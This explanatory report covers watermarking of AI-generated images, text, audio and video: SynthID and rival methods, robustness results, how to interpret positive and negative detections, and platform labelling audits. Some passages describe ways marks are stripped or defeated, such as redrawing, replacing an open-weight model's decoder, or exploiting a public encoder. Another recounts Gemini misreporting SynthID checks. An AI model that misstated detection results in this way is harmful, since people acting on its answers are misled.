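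Gaussian Shading avoids distorting any single picture. The key fixes whether each noise value is positive or negative, but leaves its size random. However, pictures made with the same key all start from the same signs, so they are less varied as a group. Text watermarks that are distortion-free only for a single response have the same weakness. The PRC watermark chooses new signs for each picture, using a code that looks random to anyone without the key. It is undetectable in much the same sense as Christ and colleagues' text watermark.

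Google nevertheless chose the post-hoc design for SynthID, mainly for practical reasons. One encoder can mark pictures from all of Google's present and future models, whereas marks built into generation differ between models and may each need their own detector. Running diffusion backwards to check for a mark is also slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect checks to outnumber generated pictures by several orders of magnitude. The drawback is that a post-hoc mark always changes the finished picture.

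Post-hoc marks are also more vulnerable than noise-based ones when another AI model redraws the picture. In Abud and colleagues' tests, redrawing was among the most destructive treatments for post-hoc marks, while Gaussian Shading and another noise-based method, MaXsive, survived it much better. This is probably because the starting noise influences the picture's overall composition, which a faithful copy preserves.

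A developer can also combine the two designs. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing post-hoc detector to steer the diffusion process towards pictures that the detector will identify as marked. Neither the detector nor the generator needs retraining.

### Open-weight image models

These differences matter most for open-weight models. As with text, users control the code, so they can leave out a post-hoc encoder or replace marked starting noise with ordinary noise.

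When a mark is trained into the model's weights, as in Stable Signature, there is no separate watermarking step for a user to skip. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which is mainly about text, recommends this approach for the same reason. But a user can still train the image decoder further or replace it with a compatible one that has no mark. The approach is therefore most useful for identifying pictures made by people who don't know or care about the watermark.

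Gowal and colleagues warn that a watermark becomes particularly easy to remove if the encoder or decoder network is public, since an attacker can use it to work out which tiny changes will fool the detector.

### How much a mark can carry

The simplest watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, can only be detected as present or absent. Others also carry a message, called the payload. A 32-bit payload can hold any of about 4.3 billion messages, enough to identify a model version or a business customer. SynthID's payload distinguishes the models and partners that share the system.

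Reading a watermark's whole message correctly is harder than detecting the watermark. If each bit of a 136-bit message had an independent 99% chance of being read correctly, the whole message would be correct only about 25% of the time. A provider can add redundancy to correct a few errors, but this leaves less room for the message. SynthID's decoder has one output for whether a watermark is present and others for the bits of the message, so a damaged image can still test positive when its message is unreadable.

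Payload, invisibility and robustness also trade off against one another. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) studies a design that spreads the bits over the picture, so a larger payload leaves each bit a smaller patch. In a 512-by-512-pixel picture, each bit would get 4,096 pixels with a 64-bit payload but only 256 with a 1,024-bit payload.

A larger payload can, up to a point, make a mark easier to detect, because an unmarked picture is less likely to match many bits by chance. But in Abud and colleagues' tests, ChunkySeal, with 1,024 bits, was no more robust than methods with moderate payloads. StegaStamp was the most robust post-hoc method overall, but its mark was much more visible.

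### SynthID's results on images

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. It puts a 136-bit payload into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, resized to those dimensions. They applied 30 common alterations, including colour changes, noise, text overlays, compression, crops and rotations, and set each detector's threshold for an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the most severe versions.

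The best competing method in all three comparisons below was WAM, the system that Sander and colleagues built.

| Alterations | Marked pictures SynthID-O detected | Marked pictures WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several alterations combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of the payload bits correctly after alterations of random strength, but only 89.46% after the most severe combinations of alterations. At the lower rate, about 14 of the 136 bits are wrong, so the message would be unreadable without error correction, which the test didn't use.

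To measure how visible the watermarks were, researchers asked people to look for flaws in 1,000 pictures from Imagen, a Google image generator, at 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. The raters did not see the marked and unmarked versions side by side. They gave 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones for each watermarking method. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the methods tested. Two competing methods did well on automatic quality measures but poorly with the raters, so automatic measures alone don't reliably show whether a watermark is invisible.

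Google tested its own product here, chose and tuned the alterations itself, and ran the competing methods with their default settings. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Google has not released SynthID's weights, which makes the results hard for outsiders to repeat. The gaps are large enough that SynthID-O probably withstands everyday changes better than the competing methods, but the exact percentages are less certain. None of the 30 alterations was a deliberate attack on the watermark.

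Google's threat model includes people who want to remove a mark, forge one, change its payload, or steal the keys or the networks. An attack is much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without the mark, so Google keeps the unmarked versions of its own products' pictures internal. It aims to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive, and doesn't expect perfect security.

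As a precaution, the watermark's pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one picture to another. The same prompt and random seed should also always give the same marked picture, so that nobody can isolate the pattern by comparing different versions. Google can update the detector at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that are already in circulation, so a flaw in an old encoder may remain a problem for years.

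### Sound and video

A digital sound waveform is also a long series of numbers. One minute at CD quality has about 2.6 million of them per channel, and an encoder can change them slightly, as it does with pixels. SynthID puts its audio mark into the waveform. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can mark sound or video largely while the model is still generating it, whereas a post-hoc image encoder can only run once the picture is finished.

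The simplest way to watermark a video is to mark every frame. VideoSeal, an open-source method that Fritz describes, saves time by computing the mark only once every few frames and reusing it for the frames in between. Reusing the mark can cause visible flaws in flat areas or during rapid motion. Video marks also have to survive compression in formats such as H.264 and any reordering of the frames. Fritz finds that heavy compression combined with geometric changes still defeats many systems.

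According to PPC Land, SynthID watermarks each frame of a video and watermarks the soundtrack separately. Google's checking tool in Gemini can therefore report, for example, a watermark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds but none in the frames.

### Finding the altered part of a picture

If someone pastes a real photograph of a shop into the AI-generated picture of a flooded high street, an ordinary detector still gives one answer for the whole picture, which is not very informative. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where edits occurred.

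WAM can produce such a map. Its detector calculates 33 numbers for each pixel, one for whether it is marked and 32 for the message's bits. The pasted shop would appear as an unmarked gap. If an AI tool had instead added a marked object to a real photograph, the marked area would be the artificial part.

WAM can also tell apart areas that carry different messages, which could show that two AI tools contributed to a picture. Sander and colleagues put five messages into five squares, each covering 10% of a 256-by-256-pixel picture. After they flipped the picture and changed its contrast, WAM still read more than 95% of the bits correctly, but it failed when they also applied JPEG compression.

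*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) describes another approach, in which the software adds a second pattern that the detector knows in advance. The detector compares what is left of this pattern with the original pattern and treats differences as edits. It is hard to make a pattern that breaks when someone edits the picture but survives ordinary compression.

Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, tested how accurate these maps are on 800 pictures from four collections. Each picture had one marked region, covering about 9–15% of it on average. They scored each map by taking the area where it overlapped the true region and dividing that by the total area the two covered, so a perfect map scores 1. On unaltered pictures, MaskWM, the method from *Mask Image Watermarking*, scored 0.90 and WAM only 0.29. Sander and colleagues had reported much better maps for WAM, but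 they used centred rectangles and a score that also counted correctly identified unmarked areas.

AI editing tools can also make a watermark unreadable. Yao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to redraw part of each picture. MaskWM's message became unreadable even when the redrawn part didn't touch the marked region, because the generator had slightly changed pixels throughout the picture. When the researchers copied back the original pixels outside the redrawn part, the message became readable again. Editing software could do the same to preserve a watermark.

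Redrawing the marked region itself destroyed the message, but both detectors still outlined the region, with scores of 0.78 for MaskWM and 0.91 for WAM. An outline without a readable message is therefore weak evidence that the content inside it is the original.

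## What a detected watermark establishes

Suppose a school checks the student's essay on the French Revolution with Anthropic's text detector and gets a positive result. (Anthropic lets educational organisations apply for access.) The school may conclude that the student cheated, but that conclusion rests on a chain of claims:

1. The essay contains the watermark's pattern.
2. Claude produced at least part of the essay.
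3. Claude wrote the essay.
4. This student used Claude.
5. The student meant to deceive the school.

The detector's statistics directly support only the claim that the watermark's pattern is present. If the key is secret and nobody has forged the watermark, we can also conclude that Claude was involved. Any further conclusion needs other evidence, such as the student's drafts or the school's rules on AI.

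### How often a flag is right

The school can't work out what share of the flagged essays are marked from the detector's false positive rate alone, because that share also depends on how common marked essays are.

Suppose an exam board checks 100,000 essays, 5,000 of which contain a watermark, and the detector catches 90% of those, or 4,500. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 950 of the 95,000 essays without a watermark, so only 83% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about 10 essays, and 99.8% of its flags are correct.

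If only 100 of the essays were marked, the detector would catch 90 of them and, at the 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flag 999 others. Only 8% of the flags would be right. Even at a rate of 0.01%, one flag in ten would be wrong.

The same calculation works for a single essay if we use odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate).

In the first example, the odds before the flag are 1 to 19 and the flag multiplies them by 90, which gives 4.7 to 1. A teacher who already has good reason to suspect an essay starts from higher odds, so the same flag leaves less doubt.

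Anthropic describes its key as a way to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" Strictly speaking, answering that also requires an estimate of the likelihood before checking for the watermark. Even if only one unmarked essay in 10,000 would score as high as a given essay, the chance that the given essay is unmarked isn't necessarily one in 10,000.

A detector's z-score is more informative than its flag. With a threshold of 4, a detector flags both an essay that scores 4.1 and one that scores 9, but the second score is far less likely to occur by chance.

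### What the error rates assume about human writing

Researchers often calculate the false positive rates of text watermarks instead of counting errors on real essays. The calculations assume that someone who doesn't know the key chooses words without regard to their scores. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025), for example, treats the scores of unmarked text as evenly spread random numbers. This is reasonable for a single token, because the hash function has nothing to do with grammar, style or meaning. For the same reason, people who write plain or formulaic English, perhaps because it is their second language, shouldn't score higher on average than anyone else, though they might with a forensic detector that relies on style.

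It is less safe to assume that the scores of whole texts are independent. A detector can correct for repetition within a text, but texts can also share phrases with each other. With a fixed key, a stock sentence gets almost the same scores wherever it appears, so if thirty students build their essays from the same template, their scores will tend to be high or low together. A teacher could then mistake a cluster of false alarms for group cheating.

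If a provider has changed keys over the years and now checks each text against ten of them, its false positive rate is nearly ten times that of a provider with one key. Even a correct detection doesn't show that a person used the AI system, because they may have copied the marked passage from a website without knowing where it came from.

A provider can check its calculated false-alarm rate on human writing, ideally from before the watermark existed. If it found no false alarms in 30,000 independently written essays, it could be 95% confident that the true rate for such essays is below 0.01%. The result might not hold for legal contracts or song lyrics.

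Image watermarks need such tests even more. Earlier researchers often assumed that each bit a decoder reads from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin toss, but Gowal and colleagues point out that this is usually false. For SynthID, they recommend comparing a picture's score with the scores of n unmarked pictures that the developers have set aside:

p = (1 + number of these pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

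If the detector flags only pictures with a p of 0.001 or less, its false positive rate should be at most 0.1%. The method requires no assumptions about coin tosses, but the comparison set must be large and the new picture must resemble the ones in it. With 9,999 pictures, p can't be lower than one in 10,000, so a provider that wants to promise one false positive in a million needs about a million pictures.

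Google can update the comparison set if people start uploading different kinds of pictures. The detector can also compare a picture's score with the scores of a set of marked pictures, and give no verdict when the score doesn't clearly fit either set.

### When a chatbot reports the result

Even a good detector is of little use if the person checking a file gets the wrong result. Many people have used SynthID through Gemini, a language model that can make its own mistakes. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer.

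In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. In *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), The Intercept describes uploading the picture to Gemini and asking about SynthID. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, and The Intercept published this as fact. When its journalists tried again a few hours later, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph and didn't mention SynthID. On the third attempt, Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

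Google couldn't reproduce the first answer, and the journalists hadn't kept the exact wording of their question. It is still unknown whether the picture ever contained a watermark. There was other evidence that someone had altered it. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was calm. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, also said that she hadn't cried.

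A clearer fault came to light in July. Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories uploaded real and AI-generated files to Gemini in different orders. In every test, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second one (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). It therefore identified a real photograph as watermarked when Schenk uploaded it after an AI picture. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this.

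A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore weaker evidence than a result from a dedicated detector, although none of this shows how accurate the underlying detector is. Anyone who relies on such an answer should at least keep the file and the question, and repeat the check in a new chat.

### Genuine pictures reported as AI

In early 2026, the photographer Georg Berg used Lightroom to separate four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress from the background of a picture. According to Heise's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026), Google's SynthID check then flagged the picture as AI-generated, although its Content Credentials recorded its origin. Berg (2026) complained to Google that false positives disproportionately affect professionals who use techniques such as selective masking. He received the reply "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" within about a minute.

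One picture can't show that careful editing raises the false positive rate, and the cause of this result is unclear. Berg's theory is that the clean masking triggered the detector because it looked unnatural. But SynthID's detector tests only for the pattern that its encoder adds, so the editing would have had to resemble that pattern by accident.

In a larger case in October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

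Such cases are bound to become more common as more people use the detectors. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google had opened its detector to users worldwide two weeks earlier. If the public tool had the same 0.1% false positive rate as in the tests by Gowal and colleagues, it would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million genuine photographs people checked, probably including a few that belong to politicians.

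### Involvement and authorship

Suppose now that the detector is right and Claude did produce some of the student's essay. Anthropic states that a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". The green-list formula shows why. Suppose 575 of an essay's 1,000 tokens are green, where an unmarked essay would have about 500. That gives a z of 4.7, well above the threshold of 4. At least three different histories could produce this score:

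- Claude wrote the whole essay, but it consists mostly of names, dates and other forced choices, so only 57.5% of the tokens are green.
- The student wrote the essay and Claude reworded a quarter of it. About 80% of Claude's 250 tokens are green, as in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and half of the rest are.
- The student wrote an essay about chatbots and openly quoted 250 tokens from Claude.

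The case of the student who quoted a chatbot is the easiest of these to resolve, because the school can run the detector separately on the quotation and on the rest of the essay. The quotation alone would have a z-score of about 9.5, and the student's own text would score near zero. This doesn't work when the rewording is scattered through the essay. Checking many short passages also makes a false alarm more likely, so the school would need a stricter threshold for each.

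If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English text carries a full watermark, but the arguments are still the student's. A history teacher might accept this and an English teacher probably would not, but the detector would give them both the same result.

If Claude corrects only the spelling and punctuation of an essay, the watermark is usually too weak to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press offices could put an AI signature on their own press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translation and may be real for a thorough clean-up, but it is lower for formatting. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that Claude produces every token again when it restructures a document. But where Claude copies a sentence unchanged, each next word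 is almost certain, which leaves hardly any choice of words for embedding the watermark.

A real photograph edited with an AI tool can carry a watermark, and a post-hoc encoder can mark the whole picture even if the tool changed only a small part of it. In April 2026, the Scottish National Party's leader, John Swinney, shared a photograph of a press event in which the billboard was brighter than in news agency pictures of the same scene. According to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*, the party said that it had edited the picture because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that "the people in the picture are 100% real". It didn't answer directly when asked whether it had used AI. If it had used a tool that adds a watermark, a positive result would have been correct but wouldn't have shown that the event was invented.

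A person may also have used Claude without knowing it. Supported Claude models watermark their text when other companies offer them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a translation app built on one of these models could leave the watermark in its translations without showing users the name Claude.

Anthropic discloses most of these limits. United Nations University argues that the disclosure doesn't help much, because professors, employers and courts are unlikely to read the company's help pages before acting on a result. A detector could reduce the problem by reporting "Claude probably produced or edited some of this text" instead of just "AI".

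### How fact-checkers use a positive result

Fact-checkers have found watermarks useful despite these limits. In July 2026, a picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media, and the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) credits the watermark with exposing the fake. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after people took screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms.

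A watermark is especially informative in a case like this, because the picture was worth sharing only if it was a real photograph. But edited photographs can carry the same mark, so a fact-checker needs more evidence to show that a scene is invented.

In *Fake AI videos depict large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets*, Full Fact reported finding SynthID in the pictures and sound of all four videos. It explained that the mark couldn't show whether AI had generated the videos or modified existing ones. Full Fact concluded that they were "almost certainly wholly generated with AI" because shop signs were garbled, flags changed shape, and people and vehicles glitched.

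Sometimes other evidence matters more than the watermark. In May 2026, social media users shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of the Unite the Kingdom march in London on 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture contained a SynthID watermark and had been online since at least February. The date alone disproves the claim, and would do so even if the picture were an ordinary photograph of another crowd.

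Other reports have claimed more than the watermark establishes. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) says the watermark in a picture of the British home secretary shows that the picture "was generated with OpenAI tools". It may well have been, but the watermark alone shows only that the picture was "generated or edited" with them.

The name SynthID also no longer shows which company's tools made the content, because OpenAI has adopted the watermark too. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* describes it as a mark on content made with "Google or OpenAI tools". To find out which company it was, a fact-checker needs the watermark's payload or a detector that covers only one company. OpenAI's detector, for example, recognised only OpenAI's content when EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification service,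 reviewed the available detectors after the summer of 2026.

A detected watermark does not show whether content is deceptive. A charity may use AI to illustrate a true story and label the picture clearly, and the watermark then only confirms the label. Someone could also delete the word "not" from one sentence of a truthful statement that Claude drafted, making it false while leaving the watermark nearly unchanged. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content, or combine it with other material, after Claude has processed it.

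### Marks that identify users

Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, but a provider could design one that does. In the simplest version, the software adds a user's number to the input of the hash function, so each user's text has its own pattern. To trace a text, the provider recomputes its scores with each user's number and looks for the number that gives the highest total.

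Fu and Russell show that this creates what they call the false detection problem. Suppose a provider has a million users and the check for each has a false positive rate of one in a million. The chance that an unmarked text matches at least one user is then

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a provider checks an unmarked text against a million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it will match one innocent user on average. If the provider checks only one user, whom it already suspects for other reasons, the chance of a false match is still one in a million. A match is therefore stronger evidence against a user the provider already suspected than against one it found by searching all users.

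A stricter threshold solves the problem but requires longer text. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, the provider must allow only about one false match in 100 million for each user. This requires a z threshold of about 5.6, compared with 2.3 for a single shared key at the same overall rate. Since the required length grows with the square of z, the text must be about six times as long.

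Fu and Russell propose a Dual Watermark that separates detecting AI text from identifying the user who generated it. A hash of the preceding tokens determines whether the next token carries a mark common to all users or one specific to this user. The detector first runs a single test for the common mark, so the number of users doesn't affect how often it mistakes human writing for AI text. But the two marks share the tokens, so each needs a longer text than it would alone. The basic version also attributes the text to whichever user scores highest, even if the runner-up is close behind, so a provider that intends to act against someone should require a clear lead.

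An image's watermark can carry a user number in its payload, which avoids a search through a million patterns. Twenty bits are enough for about a million users, but then nearly every possible message belongs to somebody, so one misread bit points to a different person. Gowal and colleagues observe that some research appears to use user numbers like this, without redundancy. With enough redundancy, a few errors would produce an invalid message or still lead to the right user.

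Even a correct match identifies only an account. Several people may share the account, a thief may have used it, or it may belong to a company whose app serves thousands of customers. The account holder may also have generated something harmless that somebody else later posted in a misleading context.

### Privacy and traceability

Fu and Russell give an example of the privacy risk. A person may ask a language model to rephrase a text so that nobody can recognise its author by style, as a whistleblower might before sending a memo to a journalist. If the rephrased memo carried a user-identifying mark, anyone who obtained the provider's keys and user list, by court order or theft, could trace it to the whistleblower's account.

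The argument for traceability is that it could replace monitoring what all customers do, which is more intrusive. If people report spam, the provider can find the account behind it from the text alone and close it. Fu and Russell consider this acceptable only if the provider tells users about the mark.

A watermark that identifies the user is somewhat better suited to tracing spammers than whistleblowers, because a spammer produces thousands of messages that the provider can combine into one long sample, while a whistleblower may send a single page. But a long memo could contain enough text to identify its author too, and the provider cannot build a mark that works only against spammers. A provider that already keeps output logs and account records also has less reason to use such a mark, since it can often trace spam through those. The mark would mainly let it trace a text after it has deleted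 its records, and many users would reasonably expect that deletion to protect them.

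## What a missing watermark establishes

If someone uploads the picture of the flooded high street to Google's public SynthID website and gets the answer "Watermark not detected", the picture could still be AI-generated. Google explains that this answer means the detector found no confident signal, which doesn't entirely rule out AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

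A detected watermark can be strong evidence of AI origin because a good detector rarely flags unmarked content. A missing watermark is weaker evidence of human origin because AI content currently often lacks a detectable watermark.

### Why a detector may find nothing

- *The system doesn't mark its output.* OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so an essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Boston has no watermark. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can turn text watermarking on, but they don't have to.
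- *Someone ran an open-weight model on their own computer.* They may have switched the watermark off, or the model may never have had one.
- *The content comes from an older model.* OpenAI's pictures have carried SynthID only since May 2026, and the company doesn't mark pictures from models it is about to retire.
- *The text is too short or too predictable.* The EU's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't require a watermark in outputs under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) or in code snippets.
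- *The signal got lost.* EBU Spotlight saw Google's detector miss a photo of a screen that showed a Google AI picture. In a Reuters test in July 2026, Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Someone may also have removed the watermark on purpose.
- *The person checking used the wrong detector.* Google's website recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but Meta has its own watermark, called Content Seal. When Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies in August 2026, it found only six.

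A detector can return a negative result for a file that is labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* explains that the company's checking service looks only for Content Credentials that OpenAI issued. If a picture has valid credentials from another company's AI tool, the result is "not_detected", although the response can still name the issuer.

### How much a missing mark changes the odds

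A detector catches an AI-made item only if the provider marked it, the mark survived and the detector recognised what was left. Suppose providers mark 60% of AI content, 70% of the marks survive, and the detector recognises 90% of the survivors. The share caught is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 38%.

Suppose also that half of all content is AI-made. Out of 2,000 items, 1,000 come from AI, and about 622 of these have no detected mark. The 1,000 human-made items also have none, if we ignore rare false positives. Failing to detect a mark therefore only lowers the chance that an item is AI-made from 50% to 622/1,622, or 38%. (The share of AI-made items with a detected mark is also about 38%, but this is a coincidence.)

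In general, if a is the share of content that is AI-made and c is the share of AI content that the detector catches, the chance is

a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + 1 − a).

The table shows what happens when more content carries a mark, under the same assumptions that half of all content is AI-made and that the detector recognises 90% of surviving marks.

| AI content marked at source | Marks that survive | AI content caught | Chance that an item with no detected mark is AI-made |
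|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 38% | 38% |
| 95% | 70% | 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 16% |

Even if providers marked everything, the chance would still be 27% as long as only 70% of marks survived.

In the exam board example, a positive result made the odds that an essay was watermarked 90 times higher. With the figures in the first row, a missing watermark multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 0.62. For a missing watermark to make those odds 90 times lower, detectors would have to catch about 98.9% of all AI content.

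The answer also depends on how common AI content is. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports GPTZero's estimate that AI generates about 20% of social media content and about twice that share on LinkedIn. With the first row's figures, an item without a detected mark would have a 13% chance of being AI-made on social media as a whole and a 29% chance on LinkedIn. GPTZero sells a forensic detector, so its estimate may include such detectors' errors.

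These figures are averages, and people who want to pass off a fake as a photograph can choose a generator that doesn't mark its pictures. If generators marked only 20% of deceptive fakes, a missing mark would lower the chance that a suspicious picture is fake from 50% to just 47%.

A missing mark is more informative when the question is narrower, such as whether a picture came from one particular generator. Suppose a photography competition receives an original file and the organisers suspect only ChatGPT. If ChatGPT marks every picture and the detector recognises 99% of unaltered ones, a negative result lowers the chance that the file came from ChatGPT from 50% to about 1%. The entrant could still have used another generator.

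A detector may miss many text watermarks even when the text hasn't been edited. OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, in the 24 official EU languages, using 500 prompts translated from English. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. At these rates, if half of a set of Romanian essays came from ChatGPT and that entire half was watermarked, an essay with no detected watermark would still have a 37% chance of being ChatGPT's. OpenAI improved the results by strengthening the watermark for languages with low detection rates.

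### How many image generators mark their pictures

The 60% in the example is an assumption. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks, including metadata. They found marks in 19 of the systems (38%).

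| Type of system | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Companies that use their own model, such as OpenAI and Google | 8 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that use a named model from another company | 6 of 15 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that don't disclose whose model they use | 3 of 15 |

Only eight systems used an invisible watermark, and five of those left it out of some pictures. The researchers could test only for watermarks with an available detector, so they may have missed others. The share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher than 38%, because the survey counts each system once and ChatGPT produces far more pictures than a little-known app.

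The major tools now seem to have better coverage. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen of the files had a machine-readable signal. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible mark.

However, the researchers found an invisible watermark in just four files, from Google, OpenAI and Runway. Most of the others had only metadata, as far as the checks could show. The researchers didn't use Meta's or TikTok's detectors, so the true number may be higher. The test also left out the small apps that did worst in 2025, so it doesn't show that overall coverage has risen from 38% to 88%.

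### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people who see a picture online never run a detector. They may see a label if the platform adds one, but a platform can overlook a mark or delete the metadata. Several audits have measured how often AI content gets a label. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, examined AI imagery in search results. Indicator posted its own AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and later repeated the test. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms, but only the videos to YouTube.

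| Audit | Sample | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI imagery in search results | about half on TikTok, 23% of 13 posts on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | more than 200 pictures and videos | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads | 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

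Instagram's apparent improvement from 14% to 82% is probably partly real, but the two tests used different AI tools, and results varied by tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received, and TikTok did not label either of its OpenAI files, although both had valid Content Credentials.

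When Rijsbosch and colleagues could download their posts again, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The exceptions were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors read, including SynthID. A missing Content Credential on a picture from social media is therefore especially weak evidence.

In late August 2026, the same researchers also collected 10,722 posts by other people from the four platforms, and three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "war", "trump" and "explosion". The annotators identified 43 of the 400 as deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label, so about one in fourteen of the 400 posts was an unlabelled deepfake.

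The real number may be higher, because the annotators counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation. In the full sample of 500, five posts had an AI label from the platform even though the annotators hadn't identified them as AI-generated.

The labelling rate was 33% for these deepfakes, compared with 61% for the test uploads. One likely reason is that the test files went straight from the generator to the platform, while other people's posts may have lost their marks along the way or never had any.

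### Whether labels make unlabelled fakes more believable

People who get used to seeing AI labels may start to assume that a picture without one is real. In 2020, psychologists found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking warnings. When some false headlines carried a warning, people became more likely to believe the ones without.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the events in the pictures had happened.

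The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled pictures by about 0.05. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labelling only some of the AI content also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

The effect is real but small. If the German results held elsewhere and applied equally to real and fake pictures, labels would do more harm than good only where unlabelled fakes outnumbered labelled ones by more than five to one. Among the 43 deepfakes above, the ratio was about two to one. But the effect could grow if people come to rely more on labels.

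Labels can also mislead people about real photographs. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false claims, each illustrated with an AI-generated or human-made picture. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't.

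But participants who saw labels on some posts were worse than those who saw no labels at rejecting false claims that came with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (a sensitivity score of 0.41 against 0.47, where 0 is guessing). Better watermarks wouldn't solve this problem, because a real photograph with a false caption should have no AI label.

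Companies that offer detectors can word the results carefully. OpenAI tells developers that a "not_detected" result is "an absence of detected evidence, not proof that the content is human-created". Google states on its website, "This is not a general AI detector". Such wording should help people who run a check, but someone scrolling through a feed sees only an unlabeled post, with no explanation of what the missing label means.

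### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because whoever runs them can leave the watermark out. Many of the apps that Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies use an open-source watermarking program with some of their models, but the researchers did not find its watermark in many of the apps.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore recommend building robust watermarks into the models. Since a few developers supply the models for a large share of the apps, this could increase coverage considerably. Someone who wanted unmarked pictures would then have to remove the watermark, whereas now pictures are unmarked unless the app's developer adds one.

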